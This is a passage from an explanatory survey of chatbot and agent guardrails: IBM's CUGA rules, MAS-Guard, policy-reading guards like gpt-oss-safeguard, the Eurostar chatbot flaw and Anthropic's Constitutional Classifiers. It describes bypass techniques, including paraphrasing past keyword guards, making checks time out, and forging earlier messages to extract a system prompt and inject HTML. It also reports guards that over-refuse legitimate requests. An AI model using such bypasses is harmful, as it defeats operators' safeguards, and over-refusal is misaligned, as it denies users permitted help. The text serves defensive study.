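The same design has since spread to *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules IBM has added to its open-source agent, CUGA. The rules can take effect at five points, from before the agent starts planning to just before the user gets the answer.

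The first point is the *Intent Guard*, which blocks forbidden requests. It looks for keywords, and developers can require a rule to match all of its keywords or any one of them. It can also compare the embedding of the request with a description of what the rule forbids, and the rule applies if the similarity passes a threshold. If several rules match, a language model picks the most suitable one and gives a confidence score and a justification. A match ends the run, so the agent never receives the request.

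Shlomov and colleagues argue that keywords and similarity searches make the system depend less on probabilities. This is true of keywords, because a message either contains them or doesn't, though a user can make the same request in other words. Their similarity search is as much a guess as the one in NVIDIA's toolkit, and they describe no further check by a model when only one rule passes the threshold.

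IBM's own demonstration includes a case where the trigger fails. A user first asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard stops the request. In a hypothetical follow-up, an attacker finds a paraphrase that gets past the guard, and the agent writes code to delete a database. A second rule, called *Tool Approval*, then pauses the run until a person agrees. Tool Approval scans the agent's code for calls to the tools on its list, so it is harder to avoid by rewording the request. It protects only against actions that someone has thought to list.

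A *playbook* guides the agent instead of stopping it. When a request matches, the system adds instructions to the agent's prompt, such as which tools to use and in what order. In one example, a patient looks for a nearby doctor, and the playbook has the agent check her insurance before it searches. Playbooks have the same kind of trigger as the Intent Guard, but the result then depends on whether the model follows the instructions, as with any policy that a model reads. A Colang flow with a fixed reply still depends on the trigger, but not on the model following instructions.

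The team measured how many office tasks the agent completed correctly with and without the rules. There were two sets of tasks, 27 about health insurance and 26 about business processes.

| Model | Insurance, without and with rules | Business processes, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% → 100% | 49.2% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 96% | 28.5% → 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% → 96% | 50.0% → 68.5% |

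These gains are large, but the agents used about 1.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge. The gains may be smaller on new tasks. Shlomov and colleagues describe each rule for the business tasks by the failure it corrects and the tasks it fixed, which suggests that they wrote the rules after seeing the agent fail on those tasks.

The results also provide little evidence about blocking, since none of the tests measured attacks. The paper credits the Intent Guard with getting the agent to decline questions that its tools couldn't answer, which fixed five of the 26 business tasks. But the appendix lists that rule as a playbook with a similarity threshold of 0.65, and none of the five rules it describes is an Intent Guard. In one of the remaining failures, the agent should have declined a request but called a faulty tool instead, because the wording hadn't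 triggered the rule. The team had even added a second playbook to catch requests that the first one missed.

### Checks in code and checks by a model

If triggers based on meaning are unreliable, it seems sensible to do as much checking as possible in ordinary code. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Oracle that uses both kinds of check, which allows them to be compared. The system protects applications in which several agents send each other messages. Code checks whether one agent may write to another, whether the message has a permitted format and whether an agent is using an ability it shouldn't have. A language model checks whether the content suits the receiving agent's role. Inside each agent, further model-based checks look for planted instructions and for actions that the user didn't ask for.

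The team ran attacks from six collections against agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra and switched the checks on in different combinations.

| Checks switched on | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Code checks between agents | 26.4% |
| Model checks between agents | 21.7% |
| Model checks inside agents | 7.8% |
| Both kinds of model check | 5.1% |
| All | 4.8% |

The code checks made almost no difference. The drops from 27.1% to 26.4% and from 5.1% to 4.8% are both within the margin of error. One of the team's examples helps explain why. An agent preparing a quiz for one student receives a request that widens the task to the records of all students. The code checks pass the message because its route and format are permitted, and only a model that reads the content can detect that it asks for too much.

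The comparison is a little unfair to the code checks, because more than half of the attacks came from collections with only one agent, where there are no routes between agents to control. But even in the four collections with several agents, code checks alone never lowered attack success by more than two percentage points. They are still worth having, because they can rule out some events completely. If the developer forbids the agent that reads the database from writing to the email service, no message can get through by that route, however it is worded. But code checks can't determine whether to allow a message that the application has to permit in some cases and forbid in others.

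Kachuee and colleagues use code to combine the checks' verdicts. If the checks disagree, the system takes the strictest decision, in the order block, ask the user to confirm, send the agent feedback, allow. With all checks on, the agents' score on ordinary tasks fell only from 50.0% to 48.4%. But developers can set a time limit for the checks, and if it runs out, the system records the delay and lets the message through. Anyone who could slow the checks enough would therefore get past them all. NVIDIA's newer engine is safer in one such case, because it blocks the text if an output check fails while the bot is sending its reply piece by piece.

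### A guard that stopped every attack

In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built for SkyWatch, a company that sells satellite images. They used NeMo Guardrails to check incoming and outgoing messages. They report that the guard intercepted every adversarial message, which would be remarkable given the results above.

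The attacks tried to make the bot send harmful or malformed requests to the image catalogue, draw it into an offensive tone or subject, or lead it away from satellite images. A language model acted as the attacker over five turns, adjusting its approach after each turn, when it received the bot's reply and a score from 0 to 1. The team counted a score of 0.8 or more as a successful attack. With the guard on, every attack scored 0.

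Gao and colleagues don't give the number of attacks behind that result. Their standard set-up used four attacker personas for each of three aims and ran each attack five times, which makes 60 conversations for one generation of personas and one version of the bot. If the guarded test was that size, it was too small to support a strong claim. Even with 60 independent conversations, a guard that let 5% of attacks through would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 60, and repeated runs of the same 12 personas provide less evidence than independent conversations would.

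Most of the attacks were also weak. When the team replaced the guard with written safety instructions in the bot's prompt, the average scores for the three aims were 0.09, 0.22 and 0.19, and at least half of the attacks on each aim scored 0. A few attacks succeeded completely against the instructions, including some that got harmful settings into requests to the catalogue, and the guard stopped those as well. The guard therefore improved on the instructions, but the test included few attacks that simple instructions would have missed.

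The attackers could respond to the guard's refusals within a conversation, but this is a limited form of adaptation. The team also used the results of earlier attacks to improve the last generation of personas, but nothing in the paper indicates that those attacks had faced the guard. A determined attacker would study this guard over many conversations and look for wordings that it misclassified.

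The team didn't test the guard on ordinary customers, which is the study's biggest gap. Many of the more successful attack personas began by requesting satellite data, as a customer would. If the guard intercepted every message in those conversations, it may have been blocking legitimate requests too. A guard that refused everything would have produced the same perfect score. Gao and colleagues found the guarded bot "overly rigid" and ran the rest of their experiments without the guard.

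## gpt-oss-safeguard and policies read at run time

A flow in NeMo Guardrails receives only the canonical form of a message, so it can't account for anything that label omits. Operators can skip the label by having one language model read the written rules and the conversation together, as Uber's guardrail does with single messages. Other software then only has to carry out the enforcement action.

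In October 2025, OpenAI released two models of this kind that anyone can download, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The numbers give their approximate size in billions of parameters. The models read the policy at run time, when a message arrives.

### What goes in and what comes out

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, from OpenAI and the open safety tools organisation ROOST, recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and a few short borderline examples. The policy goes into the system message, the part of a prompt normally reserved for the operator, and the text to judge goes into the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives its verdict in the format the policy specifies.

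The criteria in the train company's policy might include these:

```
R1. Creative writing is outside this bot's job.
R2. Never disclose another passenger's booking.
R3. Exception to R2: a parent may see the booking of a child
    travelling on the same ticket.
```

Suppose a mother asks for her son's seat number. An intent detector would return "booking", and the policy engine would have to determine whether she may have it. A model given the rules along with her message can apply R3, provided the company's software has included the names on her ticket in the input. If a stranger asks for the same seat number, the model can classify the request as a violation of R2.

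The company's own software then uses the rule number, R2, to look up what to do, perhaps refuse and flag. The guide also offers a bare 0 or 1 as an output format for cases where speed matters most. With a bare 1, though, the software couldn't distinguish the stranger from a passenger who wants a poem, so label loss would occur again one step later.

Meta built an earlier form of this design. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a list of risk categories with a conversation and answer "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories involved. Users could put other categories in the prompt, but Meta had trained the model on only six. The model also didn't explain its answers.

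Because the policy is text, one organisation can write it for another to use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced teen-safety policies that developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Why a score below 50% can be a good one

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with the general models OpenAI made them from, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It also compares them with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version, and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general reasoning model.

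| Model | Several policies at once, all correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the first test, each model received several policies together, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five, and mistakes on them were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that gpt-oss-safeguard got each policy right about 86% of the time. The same calculation gives about 85% for gpt-5-thinking. A model can therefore score below 50% even when most of its verdicts are correct, and the lead over gpt-5-thinking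 is small. The improvement over gpt-oss-120b is much larger, at nearly 14 points, and comes from the extra training. OpenAI says this training rewards a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks.

The two public collections require only one verdict per text. OpenAI itself published the 2022 moderation set, and ToxicChat contains messages from users of an open-source chatbot. All six models have F1 scores between about 76% and 83%, and gpt-5-thinking does slightly better than both safeguard models on ToxicChat.

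OpenAI names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, so an operator with a stable rule and plenty of data may prefer to train one. The model also takes a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all the content on a large platform.

### Safety Reasoner behind smaller classifiers

To limit how much its internal Safety Reasoner has to process, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers over all content to find material related to biology or self-harm. Safety Reasoner then reviews only that material, sorting the answering model's outputs into detailed categories, which helps determine how the system should respond. ChatGPT's biology monitor works this way.

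OpenAI sets the small classifiers for high recall because Safety Reasoner checks only the texts they flag, so it can correct their false alarms but not their misses. If a classifier caught 98% of the harmful texts and Safety Reasoner judged 90% of those correctly, the two together would catch about 88%.

This reintroduces a separate detector, but its label matters much less. The small classifier decides only whether Safety Reasoner will read the text. What happens to the text afterwards depends on Safety Reasoner, which has both the text and the rules.

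Even with this screening, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. When the company releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output in steps while the system is producing it.

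### Scope set by two sentences

The same approach can keep a bot on topic. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a manual page for a ready-made guardrail, gives a complete example policy in two sentences: the bot provides customer support for an online shop, and its topics include order status, returns, shipping and product questions. The developer also chooses a judging model, such as GPT-5, and a threshold, such as 0.7. By contrast, CLINC150 needed 100 training queries for each intent.

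The two sentences leave much undecided. If the train company writes that its bot's topics "include timetables, tickets and refunds", a question about an umbrella left on the train may or may not be in scope, and the model will decide again each time someone asks.

The threshold is also harder to interpret than a classifier's. According to the manual page, the guardrail acts at a minimum confidence of 0.7, yet the sample result has a confidence of 0.85 and is not flagged. The 0.85 may be the model's confidence that the message was on topic, or the example may contain a mistake. A developer should test real messages to find out before choosing a threshold.

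She should also check what happens if the guardrail can't run. By default, OpenAI's software carries on as if the check had found nothing, for instance when the settings contain an invalid model name, so a typo could switch off the scope check without anyone noticing. The developer can turn on a stricter mode that raises an error instead.

### Where policy reading breaks down

SafePyramid, the test of written policies on which even GPT-5.5 often failed, shows which features of a policy cause these failures. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 1,000 conversations, averaging about 13 turns, with three policies.

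The simplest policy has about 16 rules that a model can judge one by one. Roughly half are distractors, which concern the conversation's topic but don't apply to anything in it. For example, a conversation may mention location data without breaking a rule against publishing someone's exact whereabouts.

A longer policy adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. An exception can allow something another rule forbids, as R3 does for the mother. A condition can make a rule stricter, for example by requiring written consent once the user mentions research. A model that reads each rule correctly but in isolation will now get some answers wrong.

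The hardest policy has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in an invented framework with its own concepts and terms, so the model has to learn from the policy itself what counts as a violation. Real policies are rarely this strange, but many give ordinary words a special meaning, as a train company does with "off-peak".

The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set of broken rules. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy.

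| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because of a second score that gives credit for near misses. On exact matches, Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead in two of the three columns.

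The steep fall in GPT-5.5's exact matches exaggerates its initial decline. The paper also measures the overlap between the rules a model named and the correct ones, and these figures imply that GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 mistakes per conversation with independent rules and about one with exceptions and conditions. Since the policy had also grown from 16 rules to 29, GPT-5.5's error rate per rule hardly changed. It did get substantially worse with the invented framework, making two or three mistakes per conversation.

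For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, errors jumped earlier, from about one per conversation to between three and seven as soon as rules depended on each other. Policy length is probably part of the reason. ROOST and OpenAI say early tests suggest that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. The exceptions and conditions in SafePyramid alone add about 1,200. Their guide also advises operators to state which rule wins in a conflict and to avoid words like "usually".

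The one-rule-at-a-time results show that the model can apply an exception when it appears next to the rule it modifies. An operator could get the same effect by recording in a database which exceptions belong to which rules. That would move part of the policy engine back into ordinary software, and checking a policy of 29 rules would take 29 runs of the model per conversation.

GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as one the chatbot endorsed when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Models also applied exceptions because of a single phrase, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't hold. More reasoning helped mainly with the harder policies. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 gained 5.5 points on the near-miss score with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points with the invented framework, but the extra time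 is sometimes too long for a chatbot whose user is waiting.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on the task, so nobody knows how far these scores are from a trained reviewer's. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time, but some of the tested models' apparent mistakes may still be errors in the answer key.

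### Three stages inside one model

The Latent Policy Guardrail, described in *LPG*, is meant to keep the benefits of reasoning without the wait. It divides the work much as the older systems did. The model first analyses what the user wants, including any purpose hidden behind role-play or a hypothetical question. It then works out which rules are relevant and whether the conversation breaks them, and gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

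LPG writes out only the verdict. For the intent and policy stages, it feeds its internal state back into itself without producing words, four times for intent and six for policy. It learned to do this from a teacher model that wrote its reasoning in full. During training, LPG had to reach an internal state similar to the teacher's at the point where the verdict begins, and its wordless steps had to hold enough information to reconstruct a short summary of each stage.

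The team tested it on two collections of conversations with policies. GuardSet-X gave each example a single policy, so the team combined these policies into shared lists. DynaBench already had long lists, averaging about 14 rules. The team made it harder by shuffling the rules and, in some copies, removing the one the conversation broke.

| Guard | GuardSet-X accuracy | DynaBench accuracy | Average time |
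|---|---|---|---|
| LPG | 96.9% | 72.2% | 748 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1,296 ms |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8,383 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 238 ms |

LPG's average accuracy is 84.5%, with an F1 of 77.9%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning, is less accurate and much slower. A version of LPG that writes out its reasoning scored only about one point higher on DynaBench and took nearly five times as long.

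But most of LPG's lead over DynaGuard, another guard that reads policies, comes from the GuardSet-X collection, which LPG had trained on and DynaGuard apparently hadn't. On DynaBench, which both had trained on, the 0.4-point gap is within the margin of error. On a third collection, which was new to LPG, its F1 was 77.9%, against 77.0% for a smaller version of DynaGuard and 87.8% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. And 748 milliseconds is still far more than the 100 milliseconds that Uber allows.

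Unlike in the older systems, no other software can read LPG's finding about the user's intent, so an operator can't log it, correct it or attach a rule to it.

### What merging gains and what it costs

The advantage of applying a policy directly to the text is that its rules can depend on details that no list of intents would include. One of the teen-safety policies allows asking why a viral challenge is dangerous but forbids encouraging anyone to join in. If a detector labeled both "dangerous challenge", the policy engine could not tell them apart. None of these studies compared applying the same policy through a label with applying it directly to the text, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

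The clearest disadvantage of policies read at run time is that they are less predictable. A Colang flow works the same wherever it appears in the file, but *LPG* reports that DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when only the order of the rules changed. An operator who inserts a rule in the middle of her policy should therefore retest the other rules too. gpt-oss-safeguard also returns a judgment instead of a probability, so if it blocks too many passengers, she has to reword the policy because she can't raise a threshold as she could with a classifier.

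gpt-oss-safeguard explains every decision, but auditors can't fully rely on the explanations. OpenAI warns that they can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) likewise say that the explanations from *AdaGuard*, a later policy-reading guard for agents, aren't a verified account of what the model computed. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that most work has looked mainly at whether a guard's verdict was right, and that researchers should also test whether its reasoning applies the policy and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning.

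An auditor can make one such check by deleting the rule the guard cites and running the guard again. *LPG* did this with conversations that broke a rule, so deleting it made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B-Thinking changed its verdict in 82% of cases and DynaGuard-8B in only 36%. In the other cases, DynaGuard was presumably reacting to content that looked harmful in general. In a system with a separate detector, the auditor could at least see whether the label or the rule was at fault.

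The last drawback is that the message being judged may itself contain instructions, which a model built to follow a written policy may obey. Inan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this might allow someone to alter or bypass Llama Guard. OpenAI tested whether a user message could get its safeguard models to write something that the system message forbade. The attempts failed in 72.8% of cases with the larger model and 51.2% with the smaller one, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the general models they came from. On some related tests, such as protecting a password, the larger safeguard model did as well as or better than the general model it came from.

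OpenAI ran these tests on the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures don't measure how often a planted instruction would change a verdict. But when gpt-oss-safeguard works as a guard, the policy is in the system message and the text to judge is in the user message, and the tests targeted the boundary between the two. Feng and colleagues mark off the untrusted text and have AdaGuard treat any instructions in it as evidence. A conventional classifier can also misjudge a cleverly worded message, but it has no written instructions that the message could try to override.

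Keeping the enforcement action in ordinary code limits the damage from a message that takes control of the policy reader. If the train company's software accepts only verdicts from a fixed list, the message can make the policy reader return a wrong verdict but can't make it look up a booking.

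## The Eurostar chatbot, which checked only the newest message

Even an accurate guardrail fails if it doesn't check all the text that the answering model reads. The customer-service chatbot of Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel train operator, had this fault in 2025. Its guardrail checked only the newest message, while the language model read the whole conversation as the user's browser sent it. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found the fault, and the firm published it on 22 December 2025.

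Donald found the bot while planning a train trip, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. It wouldn't even answer when he asked how it was. Cybersecurity Italia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber* reports that every disallowed question got an identically worded refusal, which suggested to him that a separate filter was at work. A language model would normally vary its wording. An attacker could therefore learn a little about how Eurostar had built the system from the refusals.

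Willing (2025), in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, describes how the browser sent the entire conversation to Eurostar's server at every turn. Each message carried an identifier, and some also carried a *cryptographic signature* to record that the guardrail had approved them. Such a signature is a short code that the server computes from a text and a secret key. If anyone changes the text, the code no longer matches, and only someone with the key can make a new one that does.

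But the server verified only the newest message's signature. A user could alter earlier messages in the browser, and the model would receive the altered text as if the guardrail had approved it. Donald used this to get the bot to reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the model's name.

### Why the browser had the conversation at all

A language model doesn't remember a conversation from one message to the next, so the software has to send it the whole conversation each time, as Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains. If the browser stores the conversation between messages, the operator doesn't have to keep a record for every visitor, but visitors can change what is stored.

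Every message in a Eurostar conversation was the newest at some point, so checking only the newest message would have covered the whole conversation if the browser had always returned the earlier messages unchanged. The server could have confirmed that they were unchanged by verifying all the signatures.

The fault is common. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that businesses add to their websites. Eight had the browser send back the conversation history and did not check whether it had changed. About 8,000 of the 10,417 websites in the study used one of these eight. In experiments, attempts to make a bot do something unintended, such as write computer code, were three to eight times as effective with a forged history. The maker of the most popular plugin, used by about half of those 8,000 sites, fixed the fault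 after the researchers reported it, but many of the others remained vulnerable.

### Why a better detector would not have helped

This is a coverage gap. Eurostar's detector may have correctly judged every message it received, but it would miss any forbidden message that a user placed earlier in the conversation, because it checked only the newest one. Retraining the detector or lowering its threshold would not fix this.

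The usual tests would miss the fault as well, because they only count a detector's mistakes on the messages it is given. To find a coverage gap, a tester has to compare what the detector receives with what the model receives. An operator's records may not help either. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, none of the eight plugins' dashboards showed signs of a forged history, although one plugin now logs a warning.

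One reason to check only the newest message is that it takes less computation. If a user writes ten messages, checking each one as it arrives takes ten checks, while rechecking all the user's messages at every turn takes 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55. The difference matters when each check is a call to a language model, but much less when the server only has to verify signatures.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to store the conversation on the server and accept only the new message from the browser, so the user can't alter earlier ones. Microsoft (2025) recommends this for commercial services. SecurityWeek reports that, according to Microsoft's researchers, ChatGPT and Copilot aren't susceptible to this tampering because they store conversations on their own servers.

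If the browser has to hold the history, the server can verify the signature on every message, including the bot's own replies, and reject the conversation if any signature is missing or wrong. Each signature has to cover more than the message's words, because the meaning of a reply like "Yes, please" depends on the question before it. Otherwise, someone could move an approved "Yes, please" to follow a different question, and the signature would still be valid.

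| What someone changes | Detectable if the signature covers only the words? | Detectable if it also covers author, conversation and position? |
|---|---|---|
| The words of an old message | Yes | Yes |
| Who appears to have written it | No | Yes |
| The order of the messages | No | Yes |
| An approved message copied from another conversation | No | Yes |
| The last few messages, left out | No | Only if the server remembers how long the conversation was |

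Eurostar would also have had to fix its identifiers. Donald found that the server accepted made-up conversation and message identifiers. A signature can't reliably tie a message to its conversation if the user can choose the conversation's identifier. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of chatbot conversations, treats each question and its answer as a single unit, which makes it harder to present an answer as the reply to a different question.

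Unlike a detector, a check for altered text works without interpreting what the text means. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested such a check with three families of models. For each model, it caught all 126 altered histories and raised no false alarms, whereas conventional defences that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. The perfect score mainly confirms that the software worked, since a changed text will practically always produce a different code. The paper also cites an earlier measurement in which checks of this kind slowed a system by only 2% to 4%.

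Such a check can't detect harmful content in an unaltered message, so the operator still needs the detector. In an earlier experiment, the same team and a fourth researcher rewrote one of the bot's earlier answers to contain a false claim (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the claim in only 0.1% of its later replies. When the newest prompt ordered it to treat the claim as true, it accepted the claim in 94%. A check on the history would have caught only the first kind of attack, which was nearly harmless.

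Verifying each message separately can still miss a forbidden request that is spread across several harmless-looking messages. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* reports that none of the checks it tested flagged false claims that had been split into harmless fragments. The detector should therefore read the whole conversation as the software assembles it for the model, including any added documents, and the model should receive exactly that text. Anything the software adds or changes after the check reaches the model unchecked.

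Operators also need to treat the model's output as untrusted. Eurostar had its bot write answers in HTML, the code that web pages are made of, so that it could link to help articles. The chat window displayed the HTML without first removing unsafe code. Once Donald got past the guardrail, he could make the bot return other code, which ran in his own browser. He used only harmless examples. Willing says the system checked answers before users saw them, but this evidently didn't remove the code. The chat window could instead have shown answers as plain text and let ordinary software add links from a list of Eurostar's own pages.

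### Reporting the fault

Donald emailed his findings to Eurostar's published address for such reports on 11 June 2025 and wrote again on 18 June. Eurostar answered neither message, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. On 7 July, Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, sent a LinkedIn message to Eurostar's head of security. About a week later, the company directed him to its reporting programme, which Donald had already used. On 31 July the firm learned that Eurostar had no record of the report, according to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which summarises an article in The Register. Eurostar had outsourced the programme in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

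The two sides also argued over the LinkedIn exchange. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* says Munro asked for confirmation that the reports had arrived, and the head of security replied that some people would see this as blackmail. Donald objected that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. This account comes from Pen Test Partners. Eurostar told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure and reviews all reports carefully.

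Eurostar also said that the bot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, that customer data sits behind a login, and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk". Nothing Donald published contradicts this, but he didn't try to reach other customers' conversations or data, so his tests can't confirm it.

Accounts differ on how much Eurostar fixed. The company says it promptly addressed any issues found during early testing. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald saying the firm didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the problems or "if they even fully fixed every issue". SiliconANGLE says only that Eurostar addressed some of them. By all these accounts, Eurostar fixed at least some of what Donald reported, but none establishes whether the server now verifies the whole history.

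### Whether a bypassed guardrail is a vulnerability

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool that tests language models by attacking them, thinks Pen Test Partners overstated its case. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, he argues that a vulnerability generally requires someone to cross a security boundary and do demonstrable harm by crossing it, and he finds neither in the report.

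D'Angelo thinks that getting past the guardrail of a public help bot with no tools or private data only lets someone give the model different text. The leaked system prompt doesn't trouble him either, because Anthropic and xAI publish the prompts of their own chatbots. He accepts that the unfiltered HTML was a real but minor bug, since Donald could run code only in his own browser. Donald had suggested that the unverified identifiers might let an attacker place code in another customer's chat, but he hadn't shown that it would work. D'Angelo would have changed his mind if Donald had read someone else's booking, issued a refund or run code in a support agent's browser.

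He is right about the harm, and Donald wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious". The damage a bypass can do depends on what the bot can reach. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that researchers found similar flaws in Lenovo's support bot, which allowed the theft of session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how another researcher, Inti De Ceukelaire, earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in customer-service bots. Some of these bots, unlike Eurostar's, could email a transcript of the chat, and he got them to send fraudulent messages from the company's own address.

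D'Angelo is less convincing when he says that no boundary was crossed. His own list of security boundaries includes trust boundaries, and he describes the guardrail bypass as a case of the server trusting text from the user's browser. That seems to meet his first condition, though not his second. The guardrail also failed at its task of keeping disallowed text away from the model, since anyone could bypass it by editing an old message, even if there was little to gain.

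The two sides largely agree on what to do. D'Angelo endorses the advice to enforce decisions on the server, tie identifiers to sessions and stop displaying raw HTML. He also warns against "confusing guardrails with security", which is sound advice for private data. If Eurostar ever lets the bot look up bookings, the booking system should check the customer's login itself, so that a bypassed guardrail can't expose anyone else's journey. But a login check can't determine whether the bot should give medical advice or write insults under the company's name. Those decisions depend on what the text means, and when someone bypasses the guardrail, the only remaining protection is the model's own training and instructions.

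## Constitutional Classifiers and the move to checking question and answer together

Eurostar's detector missed text that the server never sent it. A detector that reads every word of a conversation can still miss a forbidden request if it reads the words out of context. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found this weakness in the classifiers it had built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It responded by having one classifier read the question and answer together, and then had to reduce the computing power this required.

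The classifiers guard against *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a chatbot to give an answer its policy forbids. Anthropic worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, which work across most questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful to that person.

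### Two classifiers trained from written rules

The January 2025 system starts from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow it to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential, because without them the classifiers refuse too much.

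gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy when a message arrives. Anthropic's classifiers learn theirs in advance, from examples that language models write:

1. A model that Anthropic hasn't trained to refuse writes questions for every category in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples or combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
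3. A model also invents new attacks, starting from descriptions of old ones.
4. The team adds ordinary harmless text, which it collects from contractors, to keep false alarms down.

Anthropic can change a rule by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. This partly answers OpenAI's objection that trained classifiers need new hand-labelled examples whenever a rule changes. The process still takes longer than editing a prompt, but the resulting classifier takes less compute to run than a general model with a long prompt.

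One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Anthropic's users see the text as it appears, so the system can't take back what they have already read. Uber's output guardrail instead holds back the whole draft until it has finished checking. Stopping the answer is the only enforcement action in Anthropic's system, although its later Claude Fable 5 can pass a flagged request to a weaker model.

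The team tested two versions. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, a practice called *red teaming*, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The team estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

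The second version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained to block information about chemical weapons, was practical enough to deploy. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four in every thousand requests. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with this modest overhead. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first generation eventually produced one universal jailbreak.

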